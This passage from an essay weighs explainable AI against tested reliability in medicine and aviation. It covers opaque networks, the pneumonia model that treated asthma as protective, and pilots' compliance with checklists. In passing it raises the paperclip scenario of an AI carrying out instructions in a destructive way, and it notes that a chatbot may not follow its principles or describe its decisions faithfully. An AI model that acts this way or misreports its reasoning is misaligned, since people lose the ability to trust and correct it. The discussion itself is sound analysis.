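Nobody can say what belief the formula expresses. "It thinks dogs have four legs" would be intelligible, but nothing in the formula corresponds to it. Saying what would have changed the output doesn't help much either. Perhaps the network would have output "dog" if pixel 2 had been blue, but in the next photograph the colour of pixel 2 might make no difference. Dennett allows an intentional explanation only where it reliably predicts what a system will do, and a supposed belief about pixel 2 doesn't reliably predict the network's output.

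They call such a network a "proper" black box. A separate program could produce a readable approximation of it, but nobody could check whether the approximation was faithful, because nobody can read the original network. Until better methods exist, they say, we have to rely on design-level explanations for these systems, which means a double standard.

One reply is that Dennett's test applies to the whole system, and the network as a whole may pass it. We can predict most of what an accurate network does by assuming it will answer "dog" when there is a dog in the picture, without using its formula. We explain a doctor's decisions by her beliefs, even though a neurosurgeon couldn't read a belief off one of her neurons either. But assuming the network will answer correctly doesn't help with its mistakes, which are the decisions people most want explained.

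The argument seems to support keeping true black boxes out of some decisions more than it supports demanding fuller explanations of them. If nobody can understand the quantities inside a network, nobody can give much of a design-level explanation of a single answer. Engineers can explain how they made the network by describing its architecture, data and training, but that won't tell a patient why it flagged her scan. How many networks count as black boxes also depends on the methods available, and researchers can now interpret some internal features that they couldn't in 2021.

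### Familiar and unfamiliar errors

Hill grants that machines may be at least as transparent as people, but argues that people are opaque in a safer way. Human thinking evolved over a long time in similar environments and works much the same in everyone, so we know roughly what to expect. If you swing a bat at someone's eyes, they will probably duck, though nobody fully understands how the brain does it. AI systems change fast, and developers build them from very different data and for different goals, so their hidden processes vary more. They may also be indifferent to things that people care about.

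Hill's extreme case comes from writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who fear that an AI might fulfil its instructions in some strange way and turn the universe into paper clips. No human decision-maker, however opaque, would choose that. For readers who doubt such scenarios, Hill raises the more ordinary worry of discrimination. People will go on being racist in predictable ways, but an opaque system might pick up prejudice from its data and produce new forms that nobody knows to look for. If it also gives the kind of plausible reasons that people give, those may hide the problem.

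Hill denies that this is a double standard. He would judge any class of decision-makers by how stable, uniform and safe its hidden processes are. If new kinds of people kept appearing, as varied and unpredictable as AI systems, he wouldn't entrust decisions to them either. And if there were only one kind of opaque AI, it changed as slowly as humans do, and we had watched it for a long time, he thinks there might be no relevant difference between it and us.

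That last concession matters in medicine. Suppose a hospital uses a network only to check chest X-rays for pneumonia, and the manufacturer freezes the network before testing it. The network will always give the same image the same score, whereas radiologists train in different places, see different patients and get tired. For this task, radiologists may well vary more than the network does, and a regulator can test the frozen network on as many old X-rays as it likes. Hill compares AI in general with people in general, but the hospital has to choose between a particular product and its own staff.

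If a new scanner produces images unlike any in the tests, even the frozen model may make mistakes that no radiologist would. And if one copy of the network misreads an image, every copy will, while a second radiologist might catch what the first one missed. MCAS was also fixed software, and it had the same weakness on every MAX. So the reply works for a narrow model only as long as the hospital uses the model under the tested conditions and keeps checking the results. It works much less well for a general-purpose chatbot, which its developers may replace within months and which people use for tasks that nobody tested.

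### Keeping to a stated reason

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, defends human explanations without assuming that they are accurate when given. He argues that giving a reason tends to commit people to it. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of relevant experience. If she soon makes a decision that contradicts this, her colleagues will call her inconsistent, so she has a motive to make experience count from now on, even if something else drove her first decision. Philosophers call this mindshaping. When we describe our minds to others, we take on an obligation to match the description, which makes us easier to predict.

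His evidence includes follow-ups to an experiment that others cite against human self-knowledge. Researchers asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly switched the photographs, and asked for reasons. Most people didn't notice, and explained why they had picked a face they had turned down. When they later chose between the same two faces, they picked the one they had defended. Strandberg and colleagues gave some people false feedback about which political policy they had supported, and many accepted it as their own view. The change in opinion was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

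Peters contrasts this with an opaque model that has a separate program to explain it. As in Rudin's rearrest example, the explaining program may cite a factor that the model never used. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices, because the explaining program can't change the model. A person who wrongly cited a factor, however, would tend to start relying on it. Letting the explaining program control the model would defeat the purpose of using a complex model.

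Peters makes a related point about medical experts. A trainee learns explicit reasons for looking at certain signs, and with practice the checks become automatic. Years later she may be certain of a diagnosis but unable to say why. Her judgement still grew out of reasons that she and her teachers once examined, whereas a network's correlations may have come from the data with no such scrutiny. Peters admits that doctors can absorb prejudices in the same way. Overall, he claims only that people are sometimes more transparent than machines, and he knew of no study comparing how well the two kinds of explanation predict later decisions.

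If Peters is right, machine explanations in a human style could mislead people. Patients who hear a doctor's reason assume, usually correctly, that she will act on it again, and they may assume the same of a program. Peters wants people to know that the program has no such commitment, though he accepts that telling them might make them distrust an accurate system.

This defence helps future patients but not the one who asked. Suppose a doctor admits a woman because she resembles a patient who died last week, but tells her the reason was her low oxygen. That explanation is unfaithful even if the doctor gives low oxygen proper weight for the rest of her career. Worse, a doctor could become loyal to a bad reason, just as people in the switched-photograph experiment became loyal to a choice that a trick had given them. Peters also takes the rarity of complaints about inconsistency as a sign that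 people mostly keep to their reasons, but few people in a hospital can compare what a doctor said about one patient with what she did for the next fifty. An interpretable model such as the admission score doesn't need a commitment, because it applies its stated rule every time.

Language models complicate the contrast, because one model can produce both the decision and the explanation. Some developers train their models on written principles, which then help shape what the models do. This is close to the influence of stated reasons on conduct that Peters found missing. Suppose a medical chatbot's principles require it to send anyone with crushing chest pain to hospital, but it tells such a patient to rest at home. A doctor can cite the principle in a complaint, and the developers can retrain the model.

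In that case, though, the developers answer for the inconsistency. The reasons the chatbot gives one patient normally don't affect what it tells the next, unless someone stores the conversation or uses it in training. Within a single conversation, its earlier statements are part of its input and may keep it consistent, which is a weak form of mindshaping. Training on principles also doesn't guarantee that the model follows them or describes its decisions faithfully. Such training probably makes machines somewhat more answerable than the systems Peters had in mind, provided the developers publish the principles and act on complaints.

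### What the person affected is owed

In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* (2023), David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue that people who make high-stakes decisions about others owe them due consideration. Roughly, decision-makers must take care to find out what bears on the case and then give it proper weight. Relying on an opaque system can violate this duty, and they consider that a weighty reason against using one.

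Suppose a doctor sends a patient home because a network rated her "low risk". The doctor can't tell whether the network accounted for the patient's worsening breathlessness or relied on something irrelevant, like the model that rated asthma patients as safer. Even if the network is right, the patient could complain that nobody considered her case, and the network's accuracy for other people doesn't obviously answer that complaint.

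The double-standard objection is that a doctor's own judgement is opaque too. The due-consideration argument avoids this objection because it places a duty on whoever makes the decision and doesn't depend on comparing brains with networks. A doctor can meet that duty without knowing what her neurons did if she reads the notes, listens to the patient and weighs what she hears, but she fails it if she decides on instinct without opening the notes. The same standard applies to someone who passes on a machine's output, but she will find it harder to meet if she can't question that output.

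This answer assumes that the doctor's weighing of the facts guides her decision. If she has already decided from the patient's appearance and reads the notes for confirmation, she has failed the duty without knowing it. The argument is weaker if this happens often, which is a factual question about expert judgement.

Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that procedural fairness, trust, and people's ability to contest decisions and plan around them depend more on justifiability than on transparency. They define justifiability as an algorithm's ability to help people understand why its decision is correct. Figures on how similar patients fared at home would give the patient something to challenge, but they cover only people who resemble her in the ways the hospital recorded. If she has a condition that was rare among them, someone still has to notice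 it and decide whether the figures apply.

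## The case for tested reliability over explanation

A hospital can count how many patients a treatment cures without knowing how the treatment works. Some philosophers and medical researchers want to judge opaque models the same way. When lives depend on the work, they would ask first how well the decision-maker performs in tests, and they doubt that an explanation can make up for poor or missing test results.

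In 2018, Cassie Kozyrkov, then Google's chief decision scientist, asked a conference audience to choose between two spaceships. One has never flown but comes with exact equations for how it works. Nobody knows how the other flies, but it has passed many tests and flown for years. Patients face a similar choice quite often, but airline passengers never do, because engineers can supply both the equations and the test flights.

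### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilize patients' moods for about half a century, and how it works is still uncertain. They could justify prescribing both drugs by their results in patients, even though they couldn't explain how the drugs produced those results.

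Treatments with a convincing explanation have sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they thought that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials showed that this was false. A theory about how drugs act led doctors to give women with end-stage breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by bone marrow transplants, and that theory was wrong too. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. They developed more lung cancer than the comparison group and more of them died, so the researchers stopped the trial early.

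Philosophers who argue from this history conclude that careful testing should count for more than explanation where knowledge of causes is incomplete. They add that doctors' own judgement is often opaque. Patients often differ from the people in drug trials, so a doctor has to estimate how age or a second illness will change a drug's effect. She makes this estimate by association, and another doctor with the same facts might estimate differently.

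The argument is weaker outside medicine. Structural engineers understand the relevant causes well enough to calculate whether a bridge will stand, and the same philosophers accept that explanations can support trust in that case. Aeroplanes are more like bridges than drugs in this respect, so the example of lithium does little to justify a manufacturer installing a part it can't explain.

The comparison with drugs sets a demanding standard for medical systems. New drugs normally go through randomised trials, while a developer can test a diagnostic network much more cheaply on old records. The philosophers who put testing first consider old records insufficient and want trials that compare each system with ordinary care and measure what happens to patients. They would also restrict each system to the tasks on which it has passed.

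### Reliability as a ground for trust

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) turn this attitude into a theory called computational reliabilism. Under this theory, a doctor is justified in believing a program's result if the program is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, staff can trust a particular chemotherapy dose calculated by a program because the program has a good record, even if nobody can follow the calculation.

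They list four kinds of evidence for reliability, adapted from work on computer simulations:

- Developers compare the program's answers with known solutions and with experimental data.
- They check whether a result reflects something real or comes from a quirk of the model.
- They look at how earlier versions and similar systems have fared in use.
- Experts in the field judge the results.

Durán and Jongsma also argue against relying on explanations. Suppose a hospital buys a second program to explain the first, and its attractive heat map makes a doctor feel that she understands. She has no reason to believe the heat map unless she can trust the second program, which may be just as opaque. This argument works well against post-hoc tools, but it doesn't apply to an interpretable model such as the admission score, which needs no second program. Still, Durán and Jongsma end by recommending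 transparency as a further sign of reliability.

A reliable result doesn't tell a doctor what to do. Suppose a program correctly warns that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. To be safe, one doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. The doctors and the parents need reasons to choose between these options, but those reasons concern the treatment and how much risk to accept, so nobody needs to know how the program arrived at its warning.

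Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar position in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, based on the failings of explanation tools. In one of their examples, a heat map meant to show why a system had diagnosed pneumonia covered a large part of one section of the lung. A doctor could not tell from it whether the system had responded to cloudy lung tissue, the outline of the heart or some texture left by the scanner. People tend to assume that the system noticed whatever they would have noticed, so the picture may reassure them when it shouldn't. Ghassemi and colleagues think current tools can't be relied on to support decisions about individual patients, and that a more direct way to make a system safe is thorough validation, which means testing it on patients whose data wasn't used to build it.

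*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* warns of the opposite danger, that doctors may dismiss a model that works because its explanation conflicts with what they believe.

IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, shows how an explanation can make a bad recommendation seem more credible. According to Santa Clara University's *Beyond Explainability*, Watson recommended a drug for a patient whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, although the drug was meant only for cancer that had. It supported the recommendation by citing a study in which the drug had worked. Doctors could see the mistake in that case. Durán and Jongsma mention that Watson's reliability also differed between a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital, so a good record in one hospital may not carry over to another.

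### Hinton's two surgeons

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued for putting results ahead of explanation in a tweet of 20 February 2020. He imagined a cancer patient choosing between an AI surgeon that cures 90% of patients but can't explain how it works and a human surgeon who cures 80%, and asked, "Do you want the AI surgeon to be illegal?" On those figures, a ban would mean ten fewer cures in every hundred patients, and few of those patients would accept that in return for an explanation.

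The AI researcher Kate Crawford replied that we should talk about the other 10%. The machine might have learned mainly from white men and do worse for women and Black patients. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average*, an essay on this exchange, agrees with her that we need to look at subgroups, but recommends the machine if the two averages are all anyone can know.

To see how much a hidden group could matter, suppose the trials behind the 90% figure included almost nobody with a certain unusual anatomy, and the machine cures only 40% of such people. The human surgeon still cures 80% of everyone. If the group makes up a fraction p of the hospital's patients, the machine's cure rate in percent is

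90(1 − p) + 40p = 90 − 50p

If one patient in ten belongs to the group, the machine cures 85% of patients overall, which is still more than the human surgeon cures. If one in five does, the machine cures 80%, the same as the surgeon. Above that proportion, the surgeon does better on average. However small the group is, the surgeon is twice as likely as the machine to cure a patient in it.

The 90% might instead be an average over all patients, including the group. Then the group could be at most a sixth of all patients, because if it were larger, the machine would have to cure more than 100% of the rest to average 90%. The machine would keep its ten-point lead, so a trial that compared only averages would support using it even for the patients whose chances it halves.

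A randomised trial could measure the average cure rate correctly even if nobody had noticed the group. The investigators would need to run it in the hospitals that will use the machine and turn away as few patients as possible, so that members of the group appear in their usual numbers. To protect the group, they would also have to break down the results by sex, age, ethnicity, tumour position and whatever else they record. A failure this large can be found with few patients. If the machine's true cure rate in the group were 40%, it would cure 16 or more out of 20 only about 3 times in 10,000. To detect a smaller gap, such as 75% against 80%, by the usual standards of a clinical trial, the investigators would need roughly 1,100 members of the group with each surgeon.

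Breaking down the results by group won't help if the hospital doesn't record the feature that sets the group apart, but the investigators could still study the failures. If the group made up one patient in ten, the machine would fail 15 patients in every hundred, and 6 of the 15 would belong to the group. Somebody who looked closely at the cases might see what those 6 had in common. So testing can rule out a large failure in any group that the investigators can identify and that is big enough to show up in the trial, but it can't do so for every possible group. A faithful account of what the machine relies on could suggest which patients to worry about before it operates on them.

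The essay proposes choosing between the machine and a human team case by case. The 80% is an average over many surgical teams, some of which may do better than 90%. The machine might fail on tumours of an unusual shape and a human team on small ones, in which case the hospital should match patients to whichever does best with cases like theirs. *Una dicotomía engañosa y una paradoja ética* (2021) likewise makes the choice depend on how complex the cancer is and how typical the patient is.

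### The pneumonia model

The model that rated asthma patients as safer is a harder case for supporters of testing. It came from a large American project in the mid-1990s, which *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) revisited. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions.

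Another team member's method produced written rules from the same data. It was less accurate, but anyone could read the rules, and one was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls taking this rule to the project's doctors. They thought the pattern was probably real, because asthma patients watch their breathing, seek help early and get more aggressive treatment, often in intensive care.

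The team assumed that the neural network had also learned that asthma was protective, but they couldn't inspect it to confirm this. They knew several ways to fix the problem, such as retraining the network without asthma patients, but they dropped the network because they didn't know what else it had learned. It might, for instance, have rated pregnant women as safe for the same reason. They used logistic regression instead, a simpler method that gives each factor a single weight. It had also learned that asthma was protective, but they could change that weight by hand.

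Ordinary testing would not have caught the error. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die when they go straight to intensive care and that 20% would die at home. (These figures are invented; about 11% of all the patients in the 2015 data died.) The model learns to give asthma patients a 5% risk. Its developers then test it on other patients from the same records. The asthma patients in this group also went to intensive care and 5% of them died, so the prediction matches the results. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the test rewards the model for learning such patterns. Breaking down the results by asthma, which would have exposed Hinton's surgeon, wouldn't help here, because the prediction for that group is accurate. Running the model silently alongside the doctors wouldn't help either, because they would go on giving asthma patients intensive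 care.

A trial in which the hospital followed the model's advice could have exposed the error, but only by sending home people who needed treatment. If the group had been rare, a few extra deaths might have gone unnoticed.

The philosophers who put testing first reply that the fault lay in using a model for a decision on which nobody had validated it, and that the remedy is to validate it for that decision. The records could show which patients die when given their usual care, but the hospital wanted to know which patients would die if sent home. Caruana agrees that the same model would be right for an insurance company, which wants to know who will actually die. The philosophers also warn that readable models can mislead, because people may mistake a clear association for a cause.

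They are right about what went wrong, but the project discovered it by reading a rule. Nobody had worked it out from the description of the data, even though the team included doctors. When Caruana and colleagues fitted a more modern readable model to similar data in 2015, asthma again appeared protective, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The 1990s rules had not included chest pain, so the team had probably been unaware of part of the problem for years. A tester could have found these patterns in the neural network by entering the same patient with and without asthma, but only after thinking to check asthma. With a readable model, people can see all the patterns without knowing what to look for. They still have to recognise a bad one, which is easy with asthma but harder with an unfamiliar blood test.

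### What an interpretable model costs in accuracy

Hinton's example assumes that the surgeon who can explain is the worse one. Rudin denies that hospitals usually face such a choice. She argues that when the data consist of meaningful items such as age and blood pressure, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. A dataset normally permits many models of nearly equal accuracy, so at least one is likely to be simple. Developers who can read a model also notice errors in their data, and correcting them can make the next version more accurate.

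The 2015 results support her view for hospital records. The readable model adds up separate effects. Each item, such as age, has a curve showing how much it raises or lowers the risk, and a limited number of pairs of items have a joint effect. The pneumonia model had 46 single items and 10 pairs, so a doctor could look at all 56 graphs. Caruana and colleagues compared methods by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died (or returned to hospital) than to one who didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5.

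| Method | Readable? | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Curves for single items | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Curves plus pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (trees built in sequence) | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The best readable model performed best on one task and practically tied on the other. Caruana says it also matched the neural networks of the 1990s on the pneumonia data. But a readable model isn't always good enough. On another pneumonia dataset in the original project, a neural network had scored 0.86 and logistic regression only 0.77. The model for returns to hospital also used thousands of items. A doctor can read any one of its curves but could hardly keep the whole model in mind, so it is readable in a weaker sense than the admission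 score.

Images support Rudin's claim less well. The pneumonia model did use chest X-rays, but only as findings such as "lung collapse", so the pictures had already been interpreted. A network that starts from pixels has no such findings to use. Rudin proposes networks that classify a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of earlier pictures, as a birdwatcher might compare a wing with one in a guidebook. On some tasks, such networks have been nearly as accurate as opaque ones. They are more informative than a heat map added afterwards, but an ordinary neural network still computes the resemblance, and nobody could do that by hand.

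All the leading chatbots of 2026 are neural networks with far too many internal numbers for anyone to step through, and no readable model can hold a conversation about a patient's symptoms. A hospital can still use a chatbot to extract facts from a doctor's notes and give them to a readable model that estimates the risk. People can then inspect the final calculation, but not how the chatbot read the notes.

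In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) compares explanation tools, reliance on tested reliability, and models built to be interpretable, and considers interpretable models the most promising for medicine. That seems right for predictions from hospital records, and a developer who wants to sell an opaque model for such a task should have to show what advantage it has over an interpretable one. For scans and free text, interpretable models may be less accurate, and the hospital has to measure the difference for each task.

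### Records and reasons in pilots and doctors

People already rely on judgements that nobody can explain, so trusting an opaque machine is not a new kind of risk. University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* gives Hinton's example of a written number, which people and neural networks can both read without being able to explain how. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, adds that people can have good grounds for trusting how a scientist categorises things, even though the process is opaque.

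An individual's record is usually too short to establish reliability by itself. A surgeon whose true cure rate is 80% will typically cure between 34 and 46 of her next 50 patients, while one whose rate is 90% will typically cure between 41 and 49. If a surgeon has cured 43, a hospital can't tell which rate is hers. Pilots are even harder to judge by results, because fatal accidents are so rare that nearly every pilot, good or mediocre, has had none.

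Examiners therefore look at reasons as well. They watch trainee pilots fly and ask them how the aeroplane's systems work. Senior doctors ask junior doctors why they chose a treatment. In both professions, a candidate who got the right answers but could never say why would worry an examiner. The questions test whether the candidate is likely to cope with a case that the examination didn't include. A good answer is some evidence of that, even if it doesn't describe exactly what went on in the candidate's head.

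Reasons become important again when something goes wrong. Durán and Jongsma note that doctors who make a mistake have to explain how they reached their decision. The captain of flight 1549 had a long record, but investigators still went through his choices second by second. Acceptance of pilots and doctors therefore seems to depend on their reasons most during training and after failures, and largely on the record of the whole profession the rest of the time.

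A frozen network can have a far longer test record than any one surgeon, which is a good reason to require fewer explanations of its decisions in routine cases. The record helps less in unusual cases, where people rely on a surgeon's understanding, and when the network needs repair, since engineers would want to know what it had responded to. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explanation tools on similar grounds in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, arguing that clinical validation alone can't prevent people from losing control of the systems they use. Whether current tools can give people that control depends on how faithful the explanations are.

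## Whether training and checklists explain expert decisions

Some people argue that anyone who reads the manuals can predict how a licensed professional will act and why. Airline passengers can find out what a captain had to learn, even though they can't observe the captain's reasoning. Airlines write procedures for handling a failed engine, a fire or a bad approach. Instructors teach these procedures, and examiners watch each pilot carry them out, first for the licence and then at regular intervals. Doctors also sit examinations and work to published guidelines.

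If that is right, training supplies a global explanation, which the doctor who admitted patients by impression seemed unable to give. It would also be better evidence than her own account, because other people wrote the manual before the decision and had no wish to excuse it. The complaint about a double standard would be weaker too, since we would already have the pilot's rules and could ask to see a machine's rules without also having to examine the pilot's brain.

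Training and checklists explain much of how the crew of flight 1549 worked together. According to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), the captain and first officer had never flown together before that four-day trip. About 17 seconds after the bird strike, the captain called for the dual-engine failure checklist, and he later recalled that the first officer already had it out. They had no time to discuss who would do what. Each could rely on the other because the same airline had trained them both, and the first officer, who had just finished his A320 course, knew at once where to look in the handbook.

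Training can explain decisions in general only if a procedure covers the case, people follow it, and it determines what they do. A captain who obeys an instruction to land at a suitable airport has followed the procedure, but nobody could have predicted from that instruction which airport the captain would choose. Boeing assumed that training and procedures would determine how 737 MAX crews reacted, and that assumption proved wrong on Lion Air flight 610.

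### Cases that no procedure covers

In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen sorted the behaviour of skilled operators into three levels. Skill-based behaviour is practised movement that needs no conscious attention, such as keeping an aeroplane level or tying a suture. In rule-based behaviour, the operator recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule, such as which checklist to use when a particular warning light comes on. Knowledge-based behaviour is for unfamiliar situations, where no stored rule fits and the operator has to reason from a goal and an understanding of how the system works.

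A manual explains rule-based behaviour best. It may give the speed that pilots should hold but not the hand movements needed to hold it, and Rasmussen thought people usually couldn't say which cues guided them in such skill-based behaviour. Inquiries and complaints often concern knowledge-based decisions, for which the manual has nothing to cite.

NASA researchers whom the NTSB cites acknowledged that nobody can develop a checklist for every contingency. Checklists probably leave even more situations uncovered in medicine. Ong, Merle and colleagues point out in *Flight rules for clinical AI* that patients vary biologically and make their own choices, whereas manufacturers build aircraft to a standard. A guideline for pneumonia may fit badly when the patient also has kidney failure and refuses to stay in hospital.

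Even where a procedure exists, experts may not consult it, even from memory. The psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues interviewed 26 experienced fire commanders for *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1986) and identified 156 decision points. The commanders compared two or more options side by side at fewer than 12% of these points. At over 80%, they saw the fire as a familiar type and took the action that usually went with it. In Klein's model, called the recognition-primed decision, the expert thinks of one option that seems to suit the situation, runs through it mentally, and switches to another only if the first appears to have a flaw.

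Pilots describe something similar. In *Resilience Through Appropriation*, Zhang, Storath and colleagues interviewed eight of them about diversions, in which a crew has to land somewhere other than the planned destination. When time was short, the pilots mostly checked whether the first available option would work, with safety as the priority. With more time, they compared airports and considered what suited the airline. Both studies rely on experts' memories of their own thinking, so they can't prove that the experts actually thought that way.

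If Klein is right, training still partly explains expert decisions, because instructors teach many of the patterns that experts recognise and the actions that go with them. Other patterns come from the cases each expert has met. Two captains with the same licence could therefore see different kinds of problem in the same failing engine, and someone who had read only their manuals couldn't predict which problem each captain would see.

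### Checklists that verify and protocols that select

Procedures also differ in how much of a decision they determine. Pilots use most cockpit checklists only to verify what they have already done. Before take-off, they set the flaps and other controls in a practised sequence, called a flow. Then one of them reads out the checklist and they confirm that everything is set correctly. A crew could do this perfectly every day for a year, and the checklists would not explain why they took off in bad weather on one day and waited on another.

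A protocol specifies which action to take when a condition holds, as the hospital's admission score does at 3 points. Airlines have a protocol for approaches to landing. An approach is unstable if, close to the ground, the aeroplane is too fast, too slow, sinking too quickly or off the proper path. *Development of Possible Go-Around Criteria for Transport Aircraft*, a NASA paper, gives the usual rule that a pilot who judges the approach unstable should go around, which means breaking off the landing and climbing away. Medicine has similar protocols for cardiac arrest, where the heart's rhythm determines whether the team gives a shock.

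A checklist that only verifies facts and steps doesn't show that a profession's decisions can be explained, though people sometimes cite such checklists as proof. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items. The team confirms the patient's identity, the site of the operation, any allergies and whether the patient has had antibiotics. These are sensible checks, but the surgeon has already decided to operate, and none of the items concerns that decision.

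Some procedures set out the steps of a decision but don't determine its outcome. Many European airlines teach FOR-DEC, which stands for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check, with the dash as a reminder to pause before choosing. All eight pilots Zhang and colleagues interviewed mentioned it unprompted. Someone who knows FOR-DEC can predict what a crew will discuss and in what order, but two crews could follow all six steps faithfully and choose to land at different airports.

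Hapag-Lloyd flight 3378 was flying from Crete to Hanover when its landing gear failed to retract fully, which made it burn more fuel. The captain passed up nearby Zagreb and tried to reach Vienna, probably because Vienna suited the airline better. The fuel ran out and the aeroplane crash-landed short of the runway. A crew using the six-step FOR-DEC method would have had to list Zagreb and the risks of going further, but none of the steps would have ruled Vienna out. The choice therefore has to be explained by the captain's priorities and what he believed about his fuel.

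### How closely pilots follow procedures

In 1993, Asaf Degani and Earl Wiener published an early study of how crews use routine checklists. According to the summary in Dismukes and Berman's *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (2010), pilots ran several items together in one call and answer, failed to cross-check settings the other pilot had made, and left checklists unfinished, often after an interruption. Some looked at a wrongly set control and saw it as correct. Degani and Wiener blamed some of these problems on checklist design, and many airlines rewrote their checklists.

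Berman, an airline pilot, later sat in the cockpit on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines and recorded every departure from procedure he could see. He counted 899, an average of 15 a flight. Of these, 194 concerned checklists, 391 concerned monitoring (keeping track of the aeroplane and of the other pilot) and 314 concerned flying and planning. Many were trivial. There were 140 late or missing calls that the aeroplane had 1,000 feet to go before levelling off.

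Dismukes and Berman estimate that fifteen departures a flight is probably well under 1% of the opportunities to depart from procedure. One airline had 10 checklists with 197 items to call out, and pilots could go wrong at each in several ways. The manual is therefore an excellent predictor of what pilots will do at any single step, but they depart from it somewhere on nearly every flight.

Individual crews also differed. Berman saw at most 2 deviations from checklist procedures on 31 flights, and between 3 and 13 on the other 29. Conditions varied too, and he may have noticed more on some flights than on others, but an analysis suggested that the pilots' own habits explained part of the difference. If so, the manual explains some pilots' behavior better than others', and passengers cannot tell which kind of pilot they have. Berman was the only observer, so nobody could check his counts against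 a second person's. The crews also knew he was watching, which may have made them more careful than usual.

The results were worse for catching mistakes, which is the purpose of checklists and monitoring. Pilots caught or discussed only 18% of the departures from procedure. Captains who were monitoring caught 27.9% of the flying pilot's departures, while first officers caught only 12.1%, although both have the same monitoring duty. Dismukes and Berman think this is partly because correcting one's boss is awkward, which the manual doesn't mention.

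In the flights Dismukes and Berman analysed for consequences, 89% of deviations from procedure had no visible effect beyond slightly weakening a safeguard. Others can be fatal. In 2005 a Helios Airways 737 left Cyprus with its pressurisation switch in the manual position, where maintenance staff had apparently left it. The pilots missed it in their preflight checks and again on two checklists, then mistook the pressure warning for a different alarm. They passed out from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people aboard died. *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) counts 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to the crew. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and didn't catch the omission with the checklist meant to catch it.

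### Slips and shortcuts

How well a procedure explains a pilot's actions depends partly on whether he departed from it on purpose. A pilot who means to set the flaps but forgets is still, in a sense, following the manual, because it correctly describes what he was trying to do. A pilot who recites a checklist from memory to save time is following a different, unwritten rule.

Berman did not try to separate the two, because he could rarely be confident about what a pilot intended. In line operations safety audits, trained observers do try. They ride along on normal flights, with the crew's agreement and a promise that nobody will be punished. *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports figures from James Klinect, who runs the organisation that collects the audits, for more than 20,000 flights at over 70 airlines. Crews made checklist errors on 26% of flights, and observers recorded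 at least one intentional departure from procedure on 49%.

The observers also have to guess at intent. If a crew misses the same call four or five times in one phase of flight, they record it as one intentional departure. The evidence is better when pilots announce in front of the observer that they are about to break a rule, as some do. Flights with no intentional departure averaged 2.1 unintentional errors, those with one averaged 3.9, and those with two or more averaged 7.5. Difficult flights don't seem to explain the difference, because the number of outside threats was about the same in each group. Some crews may be less careful in general, which could explain the figures without the intentional departures themselves having any effect.

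In one example from the audits, two requirements conflicted. A controller told the crew of a Boeing 777 to hold 160 knots on their approach. The captain told the first officer to ignore this and never informed the controller. By his account, he did so to meet the requirement to be stable by 1,500 feet. Someone who knew both rules could have explained the choice afterwards, but could hardly have predicted it.

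The rule about unstable approaches is the best test of adherence in these data, because it specifies an action and leaves little room for interpretation. In Klinect's figures, about 4% of flights had an unstable approach. Crews went around in 3% of those cases, landed uneventfully in 87%, and landed long, short or well off the centreline in 10%. Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) gives the same figures for unstable approaches (4%) and go-arounds (3%).

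If 10,000 flights come in to land, about 400 of the approaches will be unstable. The manual calls for a go-around in all 400, but pilots will go around in about 12 and land in the other 388. Someone who had watched pilots for a month without ever seeing the manual would therefore predict their decisions far better than someone who had read only the manual. Pilots' decisions do follow a global regularity, but it is close to the opposite of the written rule.

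An approach counts as unstable if the aeroplane is more than 5 knots below its target speed or more than 10 above it, so some of the 400 approaches were probably only slightly off. A pilot who has landed safely from many such approaches may think the rule too cautious. The same NASA paper cites a study of aeroplanes that ran off runways over 16 years, which found that a decision to go around could have prevented 83% of the accidents. The pilot's experience is consistent with that finding, because continuing an unstable approach can be harmless nearly every time and still contribute to most accidents of this kind.

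Pilots therefore seem to follow procedures very closely when doing so is routine and requires no sacrifice, and much less closely when it means giving up something they want, such as a landing that is two minutes away. The evidence that they comply less in such cases comes mainly from one rule. But rules that determine which action to take will often require pilots to give up something they want, since otherwise the rules would not have been needed.

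### Surgical checklists and disagreement between doctors

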